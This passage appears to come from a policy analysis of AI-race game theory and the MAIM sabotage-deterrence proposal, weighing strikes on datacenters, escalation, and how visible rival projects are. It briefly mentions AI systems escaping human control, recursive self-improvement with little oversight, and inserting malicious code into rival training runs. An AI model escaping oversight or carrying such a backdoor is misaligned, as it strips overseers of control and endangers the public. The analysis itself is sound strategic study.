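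More accurate intelligence makes attack less likely. With the same payoffs and intelligence that is right 95% of the time, the suspected state builds only about 6% of the time, and the overall chance of attack falls to about 9%. The suspected state also gains, so Jelnov and colleagues suggest it might even leak information to its enemy.

This encouraging result depends on the attack being certain to work and doing the attacker little harm. The model is meant for pinpoint strikes, such as Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which killed 11 people. Another assumption is that the attacker would always rather destroy a real bomb than live with it. If fear of retaliation lowered the payoff for destroying one from 0.7 to below zero, the excluded state would never attack, however good its intelligence. The model is more useful for ambiguous projects than for a guardian the coalition has announced,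 because an announcement would remove the uncertainty about whether it was building one. An AI company would be reluctant to open its datacenters to inspectors, who might learn its trade secrets or steal its models.

A guardian also differs from the bomb in this model because nobody could expect to destroy it once it was running. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their work with a 2008 model by Baliga and Sjöström, in which an opportunistic strong state attacks only if its enemy does not yet have the weapon. In that model, a weak state can deter an attack by leaving its enemy unsure whether it has the weapon. A coalition might likewise benefit from making rivals think its guardian could already be running, although the same rumour could frighten them into attacking earlier next time. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018) add in a later article, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*,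 that a state without a bomb may want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad.

### RAND's condition for racing

A much simpler model comes from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by the research organisation RAND. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the expected harm from a dangerous AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

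(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the left side is 2. If c is 1, each country gets 6 when both are cautious and 5 when both accelerate. But a country that accelerates alone gets 7 and leaves its rival with 3, so both accelerate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both like less than mutual caution. If c is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5 instead of 6, so mutual caution becomes stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, because once one country accelerates, the other loses c whatever it does.

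Neither country can attack in this game. Abraham and colleagues include conflict between great powers among the harms that c might represent, but only as an accidental result of haste. Suppose a country could attack, forcing both sides back to the baseline pace but losing K itself. If it could also accelerate, attacking would be better than joining the race whenever K was less than c. A country that could not accelerate, as an excluded state probably could not, would attack whenever K was less than 2 + c. If the attack worked only half the time, both limits would halve. A larger shared danger therefore makes mutual caution easier to sustain, but it also increases the incentive to attack a country that refuses to slow down.

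Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. If they commit to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Here C is what a country earns per round when both are cautious, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With the numbers above and c at 1, the term in square brackets is 1. C then only has to exceed F by 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but by 1 if the chance is 50%. Cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is also when an excluded state would be deciding whether to attack.

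### Sabotage as the best reply

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models a game in which the United States and China can each sabotage the other. When they play once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

In an example with invented payoffs, two countries each choose whether to sabotage the other's AI work. Each gets 3 if neither does and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage adds 1 to a country's payoff whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 1 instead of 3. If discovery and retaliation would lower a saboteur's payoff by more than 1, both countries would do better to leave each other alone.

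Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from a breakthrough in AGI, and finds that each makes the contest less stable. Repetition often helps to sustain cooperation, but only if the game might go on indefinitely. If the players know which round is last, nobody can punish cheating in it, so cooperation fails in that round and therefore in every earlier one. A race to AGI has no fixed last round, but, as with Fearon's gunslingers, one side's victory could end the game.

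When Root includes the accumulating risks that both countries face from misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intended, the two may instead have reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of AGI.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2024), argues that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to superintelligence should also expect rivals to attack. The argument goes as follows:

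1. Superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, it must arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it must defeat their nuclear deterrents.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would do.
3. The United States therefore cannot let China build it first, and has to race.
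4. China and Russia can reason in the same way about an American project. They would see it as a threat to their existence and might risk war to stop it.
5. An all-out nuclear war would be about as bad for them as letting the project succeed. They might instead try a limited attack by cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear means, and hope that the war stayed limited.

Katzke and Futerman take the first two premises from people who favour a race, including Aschenbrenner and Amodei, without defending them. They argue that people who accept these premises cannot consistently expect the other side to do nothing. Someone who thinks superintelligence would give only a modest military advantage can reject the argument, but also loses this reason to race.

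They consider three ways in which a project might avoid attack. Rivals might not understand its importance, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, which they think unlikely because the project would need so much power, equipment and staff. Or China might expect to win and see no need to attack. This would require a very close race, the situation in which Emery-Xu's model predicts the least safety.

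If foreign spies can steal the trained system, rivals can keep pace and the lead disappears. Security strict enough to prevent this gives rivals more reason to attack, and it probably concentrates the project in fewer places, which makes it an easier target.

Katzke and Futerman also show why a state might build a superintelligence it considers dangerous. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers losing control and living under Chinese dominance equally bad, it should build. But Katzke and Futerman also argue that building could provoke a war. If the chance of an equally disastrous war is more than about 11%, the total risk of building exceeds 20% and the United States should hold back.

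### From decisive advantage to attack

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "this project threatens our existence" to "we should attack it", because an attack can make even a grave threat worse.

Suppose that an attack has an even chance of stopping the project for good, provided it does not lead to nuclear war. Ignore lesser retaliation, and suppose that the only alternative is to do nothing. The highest risk of nuclear war that the state should accept is then:

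| Leaders' estimate that the coalition will subjugate them | If nuclear war is as bad as subjugation | If nuclear war is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | any risk | 5.3% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

The top left corner comes close to the premises of *The Manhattan Trap*. Leaders who are certain of subjugation, and consider it as bad as nuclear war, have nothing to lose by attacking. Their willingness to attack drops quickly if they doubt either belief. Being conquered is terrible, but most of a conquered population usually survives, so many governments would probably belong in the right-hand column. All these figures would be lower if a bargain made life under the guardian more tolerable, or if an attack could only delay the project.

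*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, also treats the danger as dependent on these beliefs. It says a credible promise of restraint would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, if adversaries are very confident that America will gain a decisive advantage and use it to "trample" them. It considers a less certain adversary more realistic, and modest reassurance may be enough for such an adversary. In the table, lowering a rival's estimated probability of subjugation from 30% to 10% reduces the risk of war it would accept by about two-thirds.

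If the first premise of *The Manhattan Trap* is true, an attack is also harder to time. An excluded state that expects the advantage to arrive in a sudden leap would have to attack early and on weak evidence, because it may see large datacenters without knowing whether the leap is a month or five years away. Gradual progress would give it more warning, but would also make the leader less likely to gain a decisive advantage.

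Attacks might also keep a leader from gaining the advantage that would justify attacking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that attacks, or the threat of them, can stop a leader from rushing ahead and make a large lead harder to achieve, though they do not consider the argument conclusive. If the argument is right, an excluded state that can keep causing small setbacks has less need for a large strike.

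### When both sides would rather stop

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9.5, that chance would have to be more than two-thirds. The trust required therefore depends on how much a lone racer expects to gain, which is what supporters and opponents of racing disagree about.

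In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when a race becomes a trust dilemma. Two states either pause or race, and a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty, a mutual pause between equally capable states becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe is about 0.8 times the value of a safe win. Each state would pause regardless of what its rival does only if the harm reached about 2.2 times that value.

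A state far behind is harder to restrain. If its chance of winning is 12%, racing raises this to 22%, because cutting corners saves time. Even if the leader pauses, the laggard races unless a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as a safe win would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", but both this term and their "Preemption" refer to racing, not to an attack. In their formulas, one state still wins when both pause, so a pause means slow and careful development. An excluded state could respect such a pause and still end up under the coalition's guardian.

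*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "preemption" to mean rushing to deploy AGI rather than attacking a rival. In its model, competitors always deploy too early, even if each fully accounts for its own ruin, because each ignores the equal ruin of the other. Sharing the prize reduces this problem. It would also reduce an excluded state's incentive to attack, since a guaranteed share gives that state something to lose.

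### Whose beliefs the models use

The models take beliefs about danger and advantage as inputs. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Nobody has surveyed the people who would order an attack. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the risks and rewards identically, although a coalition that trusted its own engineers and an excluded state that did not trust them would judge them differently.

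A model can show that leaders who see a 30% chance of subjugation, and consider nuclear war ten times as bad as subjugation, should accept up to a 1.5% risk of war. But it can't predict how many governments would see that high a chance of subjugation, or whether their generals would estimate the risk of war at 1% or 10%.

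## The proposal to deter AI bids by threatening sabotage

A government has less reason to start a superintelligence project if it expects its rivals to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to make that expectation strong enough to keep the peace, in an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A coalition that announced a guardian would be making such a bid, even if the guardian's instructions were mild.

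Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the proposal in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

### How MAIM would work

A rival has reason to act both because the builders may succeed and because they may lose control of their AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the risk of losing control would give even allies good grounds for alarm if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight. They call this an "intelligence recursion", and it is the activity they most want to deter.

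The attacks would come in steps. A state first spies on the project, then covertly degrades its work through hackers or insiders. If that fails, it moves to open cyberattacks and possibly to kinetic strikes on datacenters, though Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary. The last step is broader hostilities, in which the state threatens assets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the builder a chance to stop before anyone dies. It also lets the attacker learn whether they are enough, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out.

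The idea of attacking datacenters is older than MAIM. In 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an international ban on frontier AI development, enforced by countries willing to bomb any datacenter used to violate it. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, because each state acts on its own.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, since sabotage is relatively easy. An op-ed promoting the idea, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, more cautiously predicts that MAIM will "become the default regime". The difference matters because a threat deters only a builder who knows about it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects, and cyber commands little excuse to prepare attacks on datacenters. That is plausible, but these preparations don't deter rivals if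 they are kept secret. MIRI asks why we do not already see threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. The likely answer is that states have the means and some of the motive for MAIM but have not yet made the threat.

To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to agree on what each step of the ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want governments to discuss red lines, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals panic. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists further steps for supporters of MAIM. Companies could build datacenters in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what they are doing.

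AI companies worried about theft would resist the last suggestion. It also fits badly with Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing a deterrent and do not advocate attacks. The distinction is real, since explaining how mutual assured destruction works is not a call for nuclear war. But they also want to strengthen the deterrent, and a state can only do that by preparing attacks and persuading others that it would carry them out. Hendrycks and Khoja go a little further, writing that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help.

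### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side could lose its cities and still destroy the other's, because some of its weapons would survive any attack. The victim can wait until the missiles have landed and work out who fired them before retaliating, so it does not have to predict anything. An attacker gains nothing by being quick or secretive, so neither side has much reason to attack first.

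An excluded state under MAIM cannot wait like this. A working guardian might be able to block any retaliation, so the state has to act before the guardian is finished, based on an estimate of what it will become. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They describe MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation (by the definitions used here, it is prevention) and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, but they say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. They think it is unhelpful to judge MAIM by the conditions for MAD.

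That is a fair answer to anyone who rejects MAIM merely because it differs from MAD, but the political scientist Michael Mazarr makes a more specific objection. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to launch one. He admits that both superpowers explored first-strike weapons, but says their leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

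The need to act first makes timing much more important. Suppose an excluded state thinks there is an even chance that a foreign project is a real attempt to build a guardian. A strike would do the state 20 units of harm, counting retaliation and the risk of war, and a foreign guardian would do it 100. If the state waits a month, its spies will learn the truth, but a real guardian might be running by then. If a strike has a 90% chance of working, the state should strike now when it thinks a real project has more than about a 29% chance of finishing within the month. If a strike has only a 50% chance of working, that threshold rises to about 67%. A state whose strike is more likely to work loses more by waiting too long, so it should act on weaker evidence.

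The calculation also shows why warning time is valuable. A state that is confident the project needs another year can wait for its spies to report before deciding whether to attack, and may learn that the datacenter is only being used for ordinary commercial work.

MAIM also rewards a builder for finishing unnoticed. Under MAD, a country that secretly prepared a nuclear attack would still face retaliation afterwards, but MAIM's threat of sabotage ends once the decisive AI is running. Mazarr observes that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can then prevent the strike. A coalition close to completion therefore has a strong reason to hide its progress and hurry.

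The word "mutual" in MAIM also fits an excluded state poorly. If the United States and China both have advanced projects, each can retaliate for sabotage by sabotaging the other's project. A state with no serious project gives the coalition no such target, so the coalition would have to retaliate against something else, such as the state's power grid or armed forces. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries like Russia might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. MAIM is therefore weakest against the state most likely to need deterring from war, though the coalition should also take that state's threat most seriously.

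### Risking nuclear war over a forecast

A threat to fight a nuclear power because its AI might soon become too capable is hard to believe. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state would have to be willing to attack, which is a separate question from how well it could see a project and how much of the project it could disable.

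In the earlier example, leaders who saw a 30% chance of subjugation could accept up to a 1.5% risk of war. A missile attack on a nuclear power's territory would probably exceed that limit, but a cyberattack might not. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while kinetic strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the present rules of conduct. The credible threats in MAIM are therefore mostly the milder ones, such as cyberattacks.

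The threat of mild attacks may not deter anyone. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that it will suffer even if the plan succeeds. Sabotage is a form of denial, which theorists generally consider more stable than punishment. But MIRI expects sabotage only to slow a project, and doubts that a delay would deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. To make the threat strong enough, the attacker would also have to threaten punishment, which would increase the risk of uncontrolled war.

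Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can escalate gradually. A government doesn't have to jump from a diplomatic protest to a missile strike, and each small attack would show that it might go further. Delaney agrees that this could make China's threats more believable to the United States, which might otherwise dismiss them because so many of Beijing's "final warnings" have come to nothing. But each small attack also gives the builder time to move its work somewhere safer, and a builder that knows the attacker fears nuclear war may put up with the attacks.

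An easier kind of sabotage may have more effect through fear than through physical damage. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust its own models with sensitive work. A guardian is particularly vulnerable to this tactic. A company might release a chatbot that a foreign agency may have altered, but few governments would switch on an AI with authority over the world's laboratories if it might have been altered too.

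Delaney has estimated how likely each step of the argument is to hold, with China as the attacker and the United States as the builder. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its designers describe.

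The same figures give a 42% chance of serious sabotage and a 17% chance that the United States carries on regardless. These are one researcher's judgments. He treats the three steps as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. Still, he finds MAIM quite plausible and yet thinks it more likely to fail than to work, and it could fail through a confrontation between nuclear powers after the attacks have begun.

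### The RAND critique and the reply

About ten days after the proposal appeared, three RAND researchers responded in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They argue that even a credible threat might not stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. A state that halts its project loses it, just as it would in a successful attack, so it might as well continue and hope that no attack succeeds.

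This objection is nearly right, but it leaves out how reliable sabotage must be to deter the coalition. Suppose a finished guardian is worth 10 to the coalition, halting voluntarily is worth 0, and a project that saboteurs stop permanently loses 1. If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, going ahead has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the coalition goes ahead. Halting is the better choice only if sabotage would succeed more than about 91% of the time.

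If the attacker could also inflict 5 of other damage whenever it stopped the project, a success rate of about 63% would be enough to deter the coalition. If the coalition could instead get an agreement worth 3 by halting, perhaps because its rivals would halt too, the required rate would be about 64%. A modest reward for stopping lowers the required rate nearly as much as a large additional punishment, and is much less likely to start a war. MAIM therefore looks far more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one.

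Hendrycks and Khoja hope for an agreement. They argue that states would reject a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop cheating, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and needs a successful threat to get the inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to the suspected project, but MIRI expects governments to resist that kind of blackmail.

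Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If the threats focus on the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, a determined builder may choose safer ones. Protecting a project against sabotage takes money and effort that would otherwise go into research, so the threat slows the project even if no attack takes place. And if the builder protects its project but refuses to negotiate, this will confirm its hostile intentions to its rivals, who could then consider "sober next steps".

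The first two points are good, but the third is less reassuring. A builder might protect its datacenters simply because rivals have threatened to attack them, and the rivals would then treat a response to their own threat as proof of aggression. Cold War governments often misread each other's defences in the same way.

Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage superintelligence "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that states could consider such a bid an act of war. They acknowledge that few governments see it this way now, but expect norms to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

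If an excluded state accepted this view, it could describe a strike on the coalition as self-defence. The coalition would still regard the strike as an unprovoked attack on its territory, and would decide whether to retaliate on that basis. New norms would therefore help to prevent war only if both sides accepted them.

Rehman and colleagues also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other's laboratories with near paranoia. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that states cannot reliably observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, and that a known ladder of responses would at least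 make their behaviour easier to predict.

They are right that even without MAIM, states would be tempted to attack, but the doctrine can add to that danger. Once a government has told its rivals that it will sabotage a recursion, it has to prepare the means, assign officials to look for signs of a recursion, and worry about seeming weak if it does nothing. Each of these makes an attack based on mistaken evidence more likely.

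Critics also object that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and attribution of MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja credit this objection to Delaney and to Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a builder who does not know where it would come from. This is true, just as the risk of earthquakes affects where people build. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want small attacks to communicate a rival's growing discomfort, and the coalition would learn very little about that from an unexplained failure in a cooling system. An attacker that identifies itself invites retaliation, but if it stays hidden, the coalition may see an accident or blame the wrong country.

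### Nuclear guarantees

A coalition could try to protect its project by threatening nuclear retaliation for any serious attack on it, including an attack on a datacenter in an allied country. For people who would rather the United States race than submit to MAIM, Delaney recommends a credible commitment to severe retaliation, though he does not say the retaliation should be nuclear.

Such a guarantee would weaken the threat of missile strikes. In the earlier bargaining example, a strike became a bad choice when the risk of nuclear war rose from 2% to 3%, and even a guarantee that the excluded state only half believed could easily raise the risk that much. The guarantee would have less effect on leaders who feared that the coalition would lose control of its AI, because they would accept a much higher risk of nuclear war.

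The guarantee would do much less against sabotage. Nobody would believe a promise to use nuclear weapons in response to a corrupted training run, particularly if the coalition was unsure who had corrupted it. The excluded state also has nuclear weapons, so the coalition would risk its own cities by carrying out the promise. A guarantee for a datacenter in an ally's territory would be weaker still, because an American president would be risking Washington to protect a building on another continent. The guarantee would therefore shift the contest to attacks too small or too hard to attribute to trigger it.

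A pledge of retaliation could also make the attacks that did happen more dangerous. Suppose it lowered Delaney's 60% chance that China would attack to 40%. Suppose it also lowered the chance that the United States would back down, again from 60% to 40%, because the country had staked its reputation on standing firm. The overall chance of serious sabotage would fall from 42% to 28%, but the chance of sabotage followed by an American refusal to back down would stay at about 17%.

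An excluded state might also read the guarantee as evidence that the coalition meant to finish the guardian no matter what. If the state learned that a formal guarantee was coming in six months, it would have a reason to attack before then. A coalition that wanted to use guarantees to calm its rival would do better to promise that the guardian would leave the rival's own deterrent alone, if it could make that promise credible.

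### Restraint, resilience and riding it out

Mazarr would rather give both sides less to fear. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant AI would need time to turn its ideas into power, because people have to test discoveries and manufacture goods. There would then be no single moment when one country could impose itself on everyone else. He worries more about separate dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and systems that escape control. Bombing another country's datacenters would do little about most of them.

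His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with the United States and China formally committing not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, gather better intelligence on foreign programs and accidents, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, the United States would make itself resilient by hiding, dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure, keeping the ability to retaliate by many means, and preparing its society to function during disruption.

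Mazarr's proposal for protecting datacenters is almost the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants AI projects to be hard to attack so that nobody is tempted to try, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want them to remain vulnerable so that rivals feel secure. Mazarr's approach reassures the coalition that owns the datacenters, while MAIM reassures the excluded states.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also starts from the danger of an all-out race in which everyone expects the winner to gain a huge and lasting advantage. Mueller co-wrote the RAND critique. The strategy is meant to enable the United States to survive the transition whatever course it takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It calls for making the US AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter the rapidly changing military capabilities that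 AI gives adversaries. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

An excluded state could copy this approach. If it expects its forces and economy to survive a rival's AGI, it has less reason to risk an attack. In July 2026, RAND researchers argued that even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition that follows. Leaders who believed this would have a good reason to wait rather than attack.

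They would have a much weaker one if the coalition were building a guardian. A state that loses the sprint can't overtake the winner later if the winner's AI prevents anyone from building a competitor. Resilience also takes years to develop, and the excluded state in the example has about one year. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change his picture, and switching on a guardian on an announced date would be such a threshold. His promise of mutual restraint would also be hardest to keep here, because the state would be agreeing not to attack the project that might make all its other agreements worthless.

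The sequence is also a problem. If the coalition protects its datacenters first, the excluded state can see that it is losing its chance to stop the project, which gives it the "better now than later" motive that Levy describes. The resilience proposals are safer if the weaker side becomes resilient at least as quickly as the stronger one. But the proposals are addressed to American policymakers, not their rivals, and American policymakers would probably find that condition difficult to accept.

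### Fewer bids, more sabotage

MAIM would affect both how often states attempt to dominate AI and how often rivals attack those attempts. Suppose that without MAIM there is an 80% chance that a coalition builds a guardian, and a 20% chance that an excluded state attacks if it does, so the overall chance of an attack is 16%. If a widely believed doctrine of sabotage raised the chance of an attack on a bid to 60%, the chance of a bid would have to fall by about two-thirds, to below about 27%, for attacks to become less common.

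Threatening sabotage might prevent that many bids if the coalition believed the threat before it had spent much money, could not hide the project, and had a tolerable agreement as an alternative. It would probably prevent far fewer if the project was nearly finished. Private companies may also have done much of the work before any government made a decision, and MIRI suggests that governments may hesitate to restrain them for fear of losing any chance they have of winning.

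If states believed the threat of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), they would probably make fewer open bids for decisive AI but commit more covert sabotage. Missile strikes would remain unlikely because the attacker, like the builder, would fear nuclear war. The danger would be greatest if leaders announced the doctrine without negotiating an alternative to the race. A coalition that already expected sabotage would then hide its project, and an excluded state that could no longer see it would have to decide whether to attack on suspicion.

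## Whether a rival's project could be seen in time and disabled

A threat of sabotage does little to deter a rival if the state making it cannot tell how far the rival's project has progressed, or cannot do it lasting damage. The excluded state in the example has about a year to solve both problems, which are harder than finding the buildings.

### What outsiders can observe

Training an advanced AI takes so much electricity that the sites where it happens are hard to miss. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports estimates of 295 megawatts for OpenAI and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, and 751 megawatts for Amazon and Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana. Satellite images show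 the power infrastructure that feeds such sites, and their waste heat gives them a distinctive thermal signature, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the threshold at which satellites reliably find a datacenter at about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s.

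Tracing the chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. An intelligence service would do better, since Epoch focused on large sites it could verify from public sources. Even so, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

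To hide a project, a government could build it underground, where outsiders would struggle to tell it from other construction. It might also generate its own power, perhaps with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce 100 megawatts or more. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that datacenters under the sea are possible in principle but a much harder way to evade a treaty than the alternatives, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

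Hiding a project will get easier as chips become more efficient. The computing a chip does per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, work that now takes 751 megawatts will take less than 10 megawatts in a little over nine years. A guardian due next year would almost certainly need a visible site, but one begun in the late 2030s might not.

Outsiders have much more trouble observing what happens inside the building. In his AI Frontiers essay on observability, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips and datacenters. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much, and none of them is visible from the air. His example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Released in January 2025, it cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models and surprised senior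 officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

Spies can supply some of the missing information. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax". TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI says it learned of a theft of intellectual property from a leading American company's datacenter. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, so a coalition led by the United States would be easier to watch than a Chinese project. But a spy who can report on a model's progress may also be able to steal the model, so the coalition has good reason to shut out even observers whose reports would have reassured its rival.

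MIRI notes that even developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding flaws in software, and that refinements and tools added after training can improve it considerably. An excluded state could therefore obtain every document in the company through a spy and still not know whether the next model would be decisive.

### The lack of a clear red line

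A builder can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Delaney calls this "salami-slicing" and gives the example of slowly increasing the number of chips and the size of training runs. The red line that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer, an intelligence recursion, can also be crossed gradually, because AI already assists with AI research. If AI systems do half of a company's research this spring and three-quarters by autumn, with people checking less of it each month, the recursion doesn't begin in any particular month.

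Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems to want to test exactly how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft, which would probably intrude further into NATO airspace if Russia were certain that nobody would shoot at them.

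These examples show that a vague threat can restrain the state that receives it, but they are less help to the state that has to decide when to carry it out. Everyone can see a failed power grid or an aircraft over the border, but an excluded state might have to start a conflict because a foreign company's staff had stopped reading their AI's code.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite another critic, David Abecassis, who objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for any rival to respond. They answer that most projections range from months to years. Delaney thinks that would probably give China enough time to notice and respond.

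MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or concentrating them in datacenters. Outsiders could monitor such a line, but it would forbid much ordinary business and, as MIRI admits, delay other benefits of AI. A state that tried to enforce it alone would have to attack companies that were only selling chatbots, so an early red line is practical mainly as part of an agreement.

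Even if the project announced a date for switching on the guardian, waiting for that clear red line would be too late. The excluded state would have to act well before then, without being sure which sites mattered or whether the project was on schedule.

### False alarms and missed projects

Arnold describes two mistakes that a state monitoring a rival could make. It might see the rival stockpiling chips and conclude that the rival was surging ahead, when the chips were only for a national cloud-computing service. Or it might never hear about a powerful new model design, and do nothing until the rival had superintelligence.

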